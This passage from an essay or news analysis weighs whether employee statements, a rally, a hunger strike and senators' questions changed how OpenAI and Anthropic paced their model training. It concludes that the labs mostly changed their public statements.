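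Employees would have more power if they acted together. If 10,000 people in the world can do this research, and most of those who signed the July statement are among them, then more than a tenth of the workforce has said publicly that labs may need to slow down, though many signers probably have other sorts of jobs. A lab would struggle if all the signers it employs refused to work on the next model. The signers have not proposed this, but Coxon's appeal to demand different conditions suggests similar collective action.

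### What the pressure has changed

In a few cases, labs have clearly responded to criticism. Altman restated OpenAI's promise of computing power in 2024 because five senators asked about it. Anthropic confirmed that it could still pause voluntarily after readers of its new policy raised the question. It also agreed, within days of complaints about how its draft bill treated the states, to revise the bill. In each case the company changed what it said or proposed, but its research continued as before.

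The delays in training have other explanations. One is the Hugging Face attack, which prompted OpenAI's pause in August. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned, and Coxon's widely read posts may well have hurried him. But Amodei gave other reasons for the essay, and he had been worried about speed for some time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was online by June, he compared governments to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

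Anthropic announced its six-week delay on the eighth day of Callender's hunger strike and eleven days after the rally. Neither protest can have started the company's delays, because in October it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. At most, the protesters may have made Amodei more eager to talk about the delays. If Anthropic had put Callender's warning on its products, his strike would have been the obvious cause, but Pho reported that he was still outside on the tenth day.
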